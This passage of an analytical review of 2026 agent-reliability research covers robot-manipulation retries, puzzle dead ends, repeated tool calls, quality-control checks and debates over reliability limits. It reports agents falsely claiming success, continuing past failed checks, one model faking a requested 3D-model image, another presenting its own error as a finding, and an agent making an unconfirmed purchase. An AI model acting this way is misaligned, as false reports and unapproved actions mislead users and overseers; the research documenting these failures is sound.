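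This benefit is clearer than that of written notes in VRL-Bench. Memory may help more in LEAF because its tasks penalise the usual approach and then repeat exactly the same situation.

The researchers also tested which parts of the history mattered. Opus 5.5 had failed 57 first attempts, and they gave it different amounts of information for the next two:

| Information about earlier attempts | Failures recovered, out of 57 |
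|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Camera images and verdicts | 22 |
| Images, verdicts and the robot's status reports | 29 |
| Full history, including the agent's commands and reasoning | 36 |

The status reports contain measurements that are hard to read from a picture, such as how far above its target the gripper stopped. The full history may have done better than the observations alone by chance, but it clearly did better than images alone. Even with everything available, Opus failed on 21 of the 57.

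### The same choice again

Xie and colleagues examined four tasks to see whether agents changed the choice that had caused the failure. In Clear Cover, the agent has to sort red and blue cubes into two boxes, but a nearly invisible lid covers the blue box. Four models made 36 attempts in total, and none removed the lid.

After a failure, agents typically changed their speed or shifted the object slightly but repeated the choice that caused the failure. In the Card on Shelf task, one end of a card is weighted, and the card tips off the shelf if that end slides out first. After failing this way, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the weighted end out first again in 10 of 11 retries. In the Tidy Stack task, one of four identical-looking boxes is an empty carton that collapses under a load. After a collapse, the next attempt also ended in a collapse 15 out of 17 times.

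The models did somewhat better in Fit Container, where transparent end caps make a phone longer than it looks. GPT-6 Astra chose a box of the right size in four of eight retries, Opus and Sonnet each did so in two of nine, and DeepSeek did so in none of nine.

The high repetition rates apply to only four tasks, which account for 12 of the benchmark's 120 versions. GPT-6 Astra solved 86.7% of the benchmark, leaving 16 versions unsolved, so it could have failed all 12 and still reached that score. On many of the other tasks it must have changed its approach, since retries with history recovered far more than memory-free ones.

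These traps may be stubborn because the failure suggests the wrong explanation. When a key will not turn clockwise, the one obvious alternative is to turn it counterclockwise. But a card that falls off a shelf could have moved too fast or been slightly out of line, so an agent can make several sensible adjustments before it considers the weight. In Clear Cover, a cube resting on the transparent lid looks much like a cube in the box.

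### Telling the agent what went wrong

If diagnosis is the obstacle, an agent that knows the cause should do much better. Xie and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physical properties. They took each model's own failed first attempts, gave the record to a fresh agent, and allowed one retry. They added information in stages and ran every combination twice:

| Information added to the record | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
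|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| The measured error, such as the distance from the target | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| The hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| A repair known to work | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Telling the models the hidden cause brought the largest improvement, or close to it, for all three. The leading models could usually carry out a repair once they knew what was wrong. Sonnet 5.5 still failed four times in ten, partly because it was worse at handling objects.

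A ready-made repair added little, and Opus did slightly worse with it. The researchers suggest that agents followed the instructions too rigidly when an object moved slightly out of place. But Opus's drop was only three runs out of 30, so it may be due to chance.

One version of Clear Cover shows the effect of having information about why an attempt failed. When Opus 5.5 had no information about the first attempt except that it had failed, the model lowered a blue cube into the box, and the gripper stopped about 1.6 centimetres too high. Opus concluded that the cube had touched the front wall, moved it inwards and tried again, but the gripper stopped at the same height. Opus then concluded that the cube was on the floor of the box and used its remaining actions to make small sideways adjustments.

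Another fresh agent knew that cubes released over the box would land on a lid. It worked out for itself how to find the lid's height, by lowering the closed, empty gripper until it met resistance, and then how to push the lid off from the side at that height. It then placed all four cubes correctly.

### False claims of success

Agents often failed to notice that a task was unfinished. On Clear Cover and Fit Container, they claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had recorded something unexpected, such as an early stop, and explained it away. Agents looked at the scene again after the final release in only 14% of the false claims.

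When the camera could not show the problem, instructing Opus 5.5 to verify every condition of the goal raised its success rate from zero to 13%, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88%. Looking more often helps little in these cases because the agent has to suspect the surface and touch it to find the problem.

Agents also undid their own work, for example by knocking blocks off their marks while closing a lid. On the 13 tasks with records of such steps, this happened in 36% of attempts by Opus 5.5 and about half of those by GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5. The agents restored everything they had undone in at most a third of the attempts where this happened. They seldom checked a step again after marking it as done.

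When an agent in LEAF wrongly claims to have finished a task, the evaluator rejects the claim and allows another attempt. A robot in a home, with no evaluator, would report that it had finished and stop. The 86.7% figure therefore depends on an evaluator that is never wrong. Without one, GPT-6 Astra would score closer to the 50% it achieved on its first attempt.

### Requiring a different choice

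Xie and colleagues turned their findings into written instructions, called LEAF-Lite, and added them to the agent's prompt. The agent must test its assumptions with a small reversible action before it does anything it cannot easily undo. It must recheck all completed steps whenever it finishes another, and investigate any unexpected stop or movement. After a failed attempt, it must write down what it did and observed, then change at least one named decisive choice, such as the object, the order or the direction. Changing only the speed, force or a small offset does not count.

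With these instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 52.5% of the versions on the first attempt, up from 47.5%, and 90.0% within three attempts, up from 75.0%. It restored undone steps more often (60%, up from 25%), made fewer false claims of success (14%, down from 22%), and processed about 30% less text.

The study did not test the rule about changing a named choice separately, but its comparison with other robot harnesses provides some indirect evidence for the rule. RPent, which has a similar rule, raised three-attempt success to 84.2% while barely affecting first-attempt success. SenseNova-RoboRSI, which kept the whole conversation but added no such rule, reached 75.8%, about the same as with no extra harness.

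LEAF-Lite mentions no specific object or trap, but its designers wrote it after studying failures on the same 40 tasks, so it might help less on tasks they had not seen. The rule also requires only that the agent change something important, so the agent still has to work out what to change. In Clear Cover, an agent could comply by placing the cubes in a different order without ever touching the lid.

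### Dead ends that look like missed clicks

Misdiagnosis can also spoil the memory that an agent carries into its next attempt. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 levels of six puzzle games, played by clicking and dragging on the screen. GPT-6 Astra had an overall success rate of 91.7% on sets of levels, but no agent completed the hard set of a game called Bolt Unscrew, although a human player did.

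In Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place, and the player can move a screw only to a free hole. Removing a board can open up more holes. If the player fills the last free hole without releasing a board, no further move is possible, but the game does not announce this. Further clicks have no effect, just as if the player had clicked in the wrong place.

Zhang and colleagues restored 24 such dead ends and let GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, continue from each one. In two thirds of the runs, the model blamed faulty clicks for the rejected moves and tried other targets. It restarted the level in only eight runs. When the researchers told it that the board needed recovery, it restarted in 23 of 24 runs.

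But restarting did not lead to a solution. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller GPT-5.6 models, none of the 153 runs from a dead end completed the level. Of the 45 runs that restarted after a hint, 34 reached a new dead end.

The researchers then restarted GPT-5.6 Sol after a failed attempt, giving it no record of that attempt, the full history, or a summary it had written itself. It made 24 retries under each condition, and 79% of the 72 retries ended in exactly the same dead end as before. Having the full history did not make this less likely. The researchers repeated the experiment with the two smaller models, and none of the 126 retries across all three models completed a level.

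In all 24 summaries, the agent wrongly attributed its failure to faulty execution or missing observations. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan. In 15 of the summaries, it instructed itself to resume the failed attempt on the next try.

With a card explaining each game's rules, GPT-5.6 Sol could correctly state 88% of the rules in full sessions, up from 43%, but it completed only 60% of levels, up from 50%. An agent may know that a screw needs an empty hole but not foresee, several moves ahead, that it will use up the last one. Before 28 of 55 fatal moves, the agent predicted that the move would release a board.

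These results contrast with those from LEAF, where history helped a lot, but the models differ. GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly in LEAF, solving only 20% of versions within three attempts. GPT-6 Astra was more persistent on one hard Bolt Unscrew level, when it could also run code. It reached the same dead end in its first five attempts and completed the level on the eighth. The human player began with the same mistake, changed the opening on the second attempt and succeeded on the third.

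The human player reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels (75%), a higher rate than the agents' 173 of 439 (39%). The comparison is rough because there was only one human player, but it suggests that the human did better by changing the plan after reaching a dead end.

### Small models that copy a failed call

Very small models have a simpler problem. A harness normally keeps a failed tool call and its error message in the context so that the model can avoid repeating the mistake. But language models also tend to reproduce text they have just read. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured which effect was stronger in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

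The test compared how likely a model was to write a particular faulty call before and after the harness recorded its failure:

change = log P(call after the failure) − log P(call before the failure).

A useful error message should make a model less likely to repeat the failed call. With simulated office tools, error messages made all six models more likely to repeat it. The log-odds of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the failed call rose by about 1.03, which multiplies the odds by about 2.8. When the models chose between the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong ones, their average probability of choosing the failed call rose from 6% to 54%.

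Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. About 83% of the increase remained, so most of it came from the presence of the call itself. More detailed error messages made no clear difference. A repeat was more likely when the error message quoted the failed call, or when the same call had failed a second time.

To see how this affected complete tasks, Gumaan had one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks with up to six steps each. The table compares different ways for the harness to handle a failed call:

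| Treatment of a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and instruct the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the error | 16% | 33% |
| Keep both but block exact repeats | 8% | 42% |
| Delete the failed step | 80% | 33% |

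The instruction not to repeat did not clearly reduce repetition, since the difference could be due to chance. It did raise the number of tasks solved, for reasons Gumaan could not identify. Blocking forbade the last token of a failed call whenever the model had written everything before it. This prevented most repeats, and the model did not reword the same call to get around the block. But blocking did not increase the number of tasks solved, because the model often had no better call to make or wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a call.

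Deleting the failed step led to the worst repetition because it returned the model to the context it had before the failure. The model always output the most likely next token, so it produced the same call again. Some randomness in token selection would make this repetition less likely.

Within each model family, the larger model had the weaker tendency to copy, but all six models are tiny by current standards, and Gumaan warns against extending the trend to large ones. Somewhat more capable agents also repeat calls. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by several governments' AI safety institutes, describes two unnamed open models that did so in cybersecurity exercises. One made the same call at least three times in a row in about an eighth of its runs, and the other in more than a quarter. The second model often ran out of budget on the harder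 exercises, but doubling the budget hardly helped, because the model used much of the increase on the same unproductive approach.

Leading models used to have this problem too, but it largely disappeared between GPT-4 and o1 in the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read. Other causes of failure did not become rarer. Of just over 30 failures by each model, faulty reasoning caused six of GPT-4's and seven of o1's, while poor planning or choice of tools caused four of GPT-4's and six of o1's. These counts show that a model can stop repeating the same action without becoming good at finding a better one. They are not evidence that o1 reasoned or planned worse, because it failed on harder tasks. In LEAF, the strongest agents of late 2026 changed the details of their movements between attempts but kept the choice that made them fail.

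### Clicks that change nothing

A failed tool call at least produces an error message. On a website, a click in the wrong place often produces nothing, and the agent has to notice that the page has not changed. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BrowserForge*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to use websites from screenshots alone, and then classified 100 of its runs:

| Pattern | Runs |
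|---|---|
| Clicked the same point at least four times with no change to the page | 29 |
| Went back to an earlier page at least three times | 22 |
| Ended with at least five scrolls in a row | 20 |
| Finished or gave an answer | 11 |
| Met an access barrier, such as a test for bots | 9 |
| Ran out of steps without any of these patterns | 8 |
| Took no action | 1 |

Together, the three kinds of repetition accounted for 71 of the 100 runs. Tang and colleagues think the agent fails to connect an action with its effect in the next screenshot. In a click loop, it misses its target, does not register that nothing happened, and clicks the same point again.

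Some of these runs may have succeeded, since a researcher can label a run as a loop even if the agent completes the task. The model's measured success rate on the full benchmark was 33.3%, three times the share of runs in the sample that finished cleanly. The categories also don't explain why the agent acted as it did, and repeated scrolling may sometimes be a reasonable way to search a long page.

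The researchers did not test a remedy aimed at the loops. Training on tasks from many websites had raised the model's overall success rate from 25.7% to 33.3%, but they did not report whether it reduced repetition. A harness could compare successive screenshots and send the agent a message when a click had no effect. Gumaan's results suggest that merely blocking repeated clicks would be less useful, because the agent would still need to find the right target.

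### A correct diagnosis and the wrong next step

Some agents find the problem but carry on anyway. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 97 data-analysis tasks from industrial quality control. It tested 13 models, including leading systems such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.

In quality control, many calculations are valid only if an earlier check has passed. Suppose a factory fills bottles that must contain between 495 and 505 millilitres. An engineer can measure how well the machine stays within these limits with a capability index:

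C_p = (upper limit − lower limit) / (6 × standard deviation).

If the standard deviation is 1 millilitre, the index is 10/6, or about 1.67, which most factories would consider good. But the index is valid only if the process is stable. If the machine drifts during the day, an index calculated from the morning's bottles is a poor guide to the afternoon's. The engineer should check a control chart for drift and find the cause of any drift before calculating the index.

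The benchmark pairs versions of a task that reach the same decision point with different data. In one version a check passes and the agent should continue, while in the other it fails and the agent should stop or change course. On average, the models chose correctly in 92% of the cases where they should have continued, but in only 19% of those where they should have stopped or changed course.

The 13 models did worst on 18 tasks that required them to switch to a different analysis. Each model attempted every task three times. Eleven models did not get all three attempts right on any task, and the other two did so on at most two tasks. On their first attempts, the models followed the correct route in only six of 234 runs. In 216, they calculated capability indices after the control chart had shown that the process was unstable.

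In 272 decisions that called for stopping or changing course, the agent had correctly reported the result of a failed check, but it continued anyway in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201 cases, the failed check appears in the record before the invalid analysis, so the agent had not discovered the problem too late. Repeating the check in another attempt will not help if the agent ignores the result again.

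The automatic scoring is strict because it counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves it out of its final report. Quality-control experts therefore reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the models. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases that called for stopping or changing course, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 61%. In the remaining cases, the agent withheld the invalid result, used an acceptable alternative or took the right route from the start. A customer would be misled less often than the score of 19% suggests, but still far too often for unsupervised work.

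Peng and colleagues first tried telling the agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should stop, but fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should continue. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not improve, and 12 of the 13 models remained below 50% in the cases where they should stop.

In a follow-up with these two models on 32 tasks, the researchers instead told the models which checks had to pass before a given analysis. When DeepSeek should not continue, its accuracy was 44% with this rule, compared with 19% when it only had permission to stop. It remained about as good at continuing when it should. The same rule lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 42 percentage points when it should continue. Automatic reminders during the task added little for DeepSeek beyond the rule. An instruction that corrects one model's habit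 can therefore make another too cautious, so a developer would need to test both when a model continues and when it stops before relying on the instruction.

The wording of such a rule can affect how well models apply it. Peng and colleagues gave three OpenAI models similar tasks in genetics, with instructions that either explained what to do when a check failed or stated only the numerical thresholds. With the explanation, the models made 20 of 24 decisions to stop or change course correctly on their first attempts, compared with 17 without it. The gap came mainly from a check for hidden differences in ancestry between the groups being compared. The models handled a failure of this check correctly in four of six cases with the explanation and in none of six without it.

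## Is brittleness a general limit on reliability?

The strongest agents of late 2026 still have failures that survive repeated attempts and careful instructions. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument:

1. Training covers only part of what real work brings.
2. Work keeps producing unfamiliar cases.
3. Models fail abruptly on such cases.
4. Trial and error cannot repair a failure that nobody detects, that nobody can undo, or whose cause the agent misjudges.
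5. Agents that work unattended will therefore stay below the reliability that demanding uses need.

Even if the four premises are true, the conclusion depends on numbers. Suppose 10% of an agent's cases are unfamiliar, it fails on 40% of those, and trial and error repairs three quarters of the failures. If it never fails on familiar cases, its overall failure rate is

10% × 40% × 25% = 1%.

That failure rate might be fine for sorting email, but it is far too high for paying out pensions. If the share of unfamiliar cases and the failure rate on them both halve, and the share of failures repaired rises to 90%, the overall failure rate drops to 0.1%, even though every premise of the sceptic's argument still holds. To establish a general limit, the sceptic has to show that these quantities will stop improving before the overall rate is low enough.

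### What training has to cover

Training is always incomplete, since a model cannot have seen, for example, a contract that a company signed last week. But perhaps it only needs to read the contract when the task comes up and apply general skills to it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Remote Labor Index*, a test of agents on real freelance projects. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people took next. Because language models have more general skills, Mazeika and colleagues expect that a model able to do all of today's remote work, without merely having learned the test, could probably do new jobs as they arise.

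One reply is that much of what a worker knows is not written down. METR points out that real work draws on earlier conversations, unspoken know-how and familiarity with existing code, while its own tests are self-contained. It compares a two-hour task in its tests to two hours' work by a new hire or outside contractor. An agent that does well on these tasks may still be unable to do what an experienced employee does in two hours.

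*WorkWorlds* (2026) measured part of this gap. In many tests of office work, an expert prepares the files for each task, whereas a real employee has to find the relevant material among all the company's files. When agents received everything the employee could see instead of the expert's selection, the share of grading criteria they met fell from 76.7% to 68.0%. This drop is moderate, and it may come from having more to search through rather than from unfamiliar content.

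### How often work departs from routine

A company could try to give agents only routine cases. Most invoices resemble earlier ones, and the company can change its forms and procedures to make invoices even more alike. Developers can also train the next model on last year's odd cases.

Sorting cases this way, however, requires someone to recognise the unusual ones in advance. Agents' confidence ratings often fail to distinguish failures from successes, even after the attempt. Some unusual cases also look routine, like the robot tasks in LEAF.

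Rare cases matter more as the required reliability rises. If one case in 50 is unfamiliar and the agent fails on half of those, those failures alone amount to 1% of all cases. To cut its total failure rate to 0.1% with the same mix of work, the agent would have to succeed on 95% of the unfamiliar cases and make no mistakes on the rest.

METR also doubts that most jobs consist of well-specified tasks, since jobs usually involve other people and results that no program can grade. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. This supports the second premise, although messy work can be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

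### Sudden failures and ordinary shortfalls

The claim that models fail abruptly on unfamiliar tasks lost much of its support in 2026. The best score on the invented games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% within eight months, though only in a harness that preserved the models' reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). An agent can therefore be reliable on a hard task that has no prepared solution.

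A sceptic can reply that these tasks suit trial and error because the agent can see the result of each attempt. A move in a game changes the screen, and an attempted break-in either gains access or fails. Office work often gives no such feedback, and agents do worse at it.

But many failures in office work are not abrupt. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks requiring judgement. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one.

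Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results. Still, an agent that meets two thirds of the criteria has done mediocre work rather than failed completely. A cluttered chart is evidence of brittleness only if the same agent makes good charts under slightly different conditions. The newest models also fall short. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

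The sceptic could drop the word "abruptly" and claim only that models fail too often on unfamiliar work. That claim is easier to defend, but it is as much about insufficient capability as about brittleness.

### Repairs from outside the agent

If an agent cannot detect, undo or diagnose a failure, developers can give it a copy of the data to practise on, a second agent to check its work, and a person to ask when it is stuck. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, describes how a second agent improved results on the Remote Labor Index. Agents tended to overrate their own work, so the second agent opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back until it passed or the budget ran out.

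The same organisation found that a model is still a poor substitute for a human judge. It built an automatic judge and set its threshold so that it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did. The judge then accepted far too much of the newer models' work, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if it accepted every project that people did, about two thirds of its acceptances were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to provide a picture of its 3D model of a bathroom, but it faked the picture with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which agents are not yet good at.

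Repeating an experiment can also fail to expose a wrong diagnosis. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Repeating the experiment with the same limit would probably have produced a similar result, which would have seemed to support the false finding. A colleague who asked about the limit could have quickly corrected the mistake.

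So the fourth premise is strongest for an agent that works alone with weak checks, and it applies much less to an agent whose mistakes people can see and reverse. Companies can choose which arrangement to use.

### How much reliability a task requires

A person who reviews an agent's output absorbs many of its failures. When an agent works unattended, its mistakes go straight to the customer or into the company's records. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests, and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten:

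| Agent's success rate | Failures that get through unattended | Failures that get through with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 |

A reviewer who catches nine in ten errors adds one nine of reliability. This helps explain why, as Rabanser and colleagues note, programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. But the reviewer has to check every result, and people get careless when almost everything they check is correct.

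Variation is welcome in some assisted uses, such as writing stories, but unexpected behavior is less acceptable in unattended systems. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation and that a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. They recommend that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to unattended use.

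Estimates of the required reliability vary with the use. METR (2026) says some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier round of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the figure for unattended, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%.

#### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

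The second of these figures comes from their answer to the objection that if an agent almost never fails, it may not matter whether its few failures are predictable. On this view, reliability would need no separate attention, because improving accuracy would eventually make agents reliable enough.

Strictly speaking, this is true only at perfect accuracy, since an agent that makes any mistakes can make them in better or worse ways. An agent that fails on 1% of payments by refusing to make them is much safer than one that fails on 1% by paying the wrong person. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would stop being an issue in practice at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, but they do not think language model agents are on track to get there.

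They expect each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard to reach as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They therefore reject a straight-line projection of their own scores, which would have agents reach perfect reliability in about three years, but acknowledge that they may turn out to be wrong.

If each nine is equally hard, however, steady effort will keep adding nines. An industry that needed two years for each would take four years to go from 90% to 99.9% reliability. The need for more nines would then only delay the use of agents, unless the work became harder or progress slowed. Rabanser and colleagues expect only that reliability will hold back the use of agents unless developers work on it separately from accuracy.

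### The dispute over time horizons

Gary Marcus makes a related objection to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that agents complete at a given success rate. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) responded to alarm over METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus called the model awfully good at coding compared with its predecessors. But he argued that a measure based on 50% success doesn't show whether a model is dependable, and he considers dependability the key problem with generative AI. He pointed out that there were no data for 95% or 99% success and that the tasks covered only software.

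He also doubted that the trend would continue, since fast early growth need not last. He thought much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters and verification programs, which work best in mathematics and coding and may help less elsewhere. Users need not care whether reliability comes from the model or its tools, but if he is right, progress in software is a poor guide to progress on work that no program can check.

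METR partly agrees, and warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do any eight-hour job. But it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow much as those at 50% and 80% have. METR and Marcus disagree mainly about how much the trends at those two levels can tell us about a higher level that nobody has measured.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, shows how estimates of horizon length can be far off even if the trend is roughly right. It estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. But it finds that this changes forecasts by only about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the delay is about a year if horizons double every three and a half months, and nearly two years if they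 double every seven.

Other critics think fixed success rates understate progress, because people fail too. The professionals in METR's tests had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, shorter than GPT-5's. Agents would look much closer to human performance if they were measured against those people instead of a fixed 50% or 80% success rate. They could also overtake people on long tasks without ever becoming highly reliable at them.

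This is a fair point about what counts as human-level, but those professionals are a weak standard. METR says they often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. They also lacked the colleagues and background knowledge that people have at work. A hospital that needs a correct prescription 99.9% of the time still needs that rate even if a tired doctor would do no better. Comparison with people is useful when an employer is deciding whom to give the work to, but some work needs a fixed threshold because failures above a certain rate are unacceptable from anyone.

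### Results on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index resembles paid work more closely than most tests do. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers the client's instructions, the input files and their own finished work. The projects include architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

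An agent receives the instructions and files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the freelancer's work and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score is the share of projects that pass:

| Published | Model | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
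| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In May, Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20% and perhaps under 10%. Fable 5 scored in that range two months later, but by November Anthropic's best score was above 40%.

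Part of the rise comes from the test setup rather than better models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and the critic described above. It also set a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents had reached a general limit in 2025.

The most detailed evidence on why projects fail comes from the 2025 agents. Mazeika and colleagues classified the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 judgments. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' results, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A project could have more than one fault. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one picture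 to the next.

Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to agents that could not check their own work, particularly when they had to look at it, listen to it or try it out. An agent might write the code for a game but be unable to play it well enough to notice what was wrong. By July 2026 some faults were subtler. For example, Fable 5 designed a convincing engagement ring, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a professional jeweller.

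These faults do not all support the argument from brittleness. An unusable file or a video of the wrong length is a basic error that an agent could catch and fix. A crude drawing shows a lack of skill, and a retry would probably produce another crude drawing. A test of brittleness would need slightly altered versions of the same projects, which the index does not include. The index's score also does not show whether Fable 5.2 would succeed on the same 41.3% of projects next time.

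The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the test includes only projects that a freelancer completed successfully. Another freelancer with the same instructions might have missed the deadline or done worse work. But the test also leaves out projects that require talking with a client or working in a team, where agents may well do worse.

Agents did not succeed less often on the projects that take people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours, yet failed to transcribe music or test a game in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly. Errors accumulating over many steps therefore cannot be the main reason they failed. The kind of work mattered more than its length, which fits the idea that models do well at work their training covered thoroughly, but also the simpler explanation that they are worse at seeing,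 hearing and operating software than at writing.

### Permanent limit, present limit or delay

A limit in principle would apply to every language model, however developers trained it and whatever they built around it. Incomplete training does not prove that such a limit exists, because people's training is incomplete too. Aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No single pilot could guarantee that rate, so airlines rely on duplicate equipment, checklists and a second pilot. But duplicates help only if they fail for different reasons, and two copies of the same model are likely to fail on the same tasks. A company may need different models, ordinary software or people to get the same protection.

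Brittleness may be a limit only of present models, caused by the way developers now build them. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so after a thousand cases at one company, an agent retains only what its notes and files contain. A human employee would by then have a sense of which cases are unusual. If this lack of learning is the main obstacle, more training of the current kind may not remove it, but a system that kept learning on the job could. Better notes might also be enough for many jobs.

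There is direct evidence that some of the gap is temporary. Epoch dropped chart-making, a basic task, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow as models reach the standard for each. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

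These gaps closed at success rates between "most of the time" and 90%. An agent can reach that level quickly and still be years away from 99.9%, and it is difficult to tell when it has reached 99.9%. Twelve successes in 12 runs, as in the hacking test, are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 98% takes about 150 successes in a row, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. Few tests of long, realistic work have run any task even 20 times.
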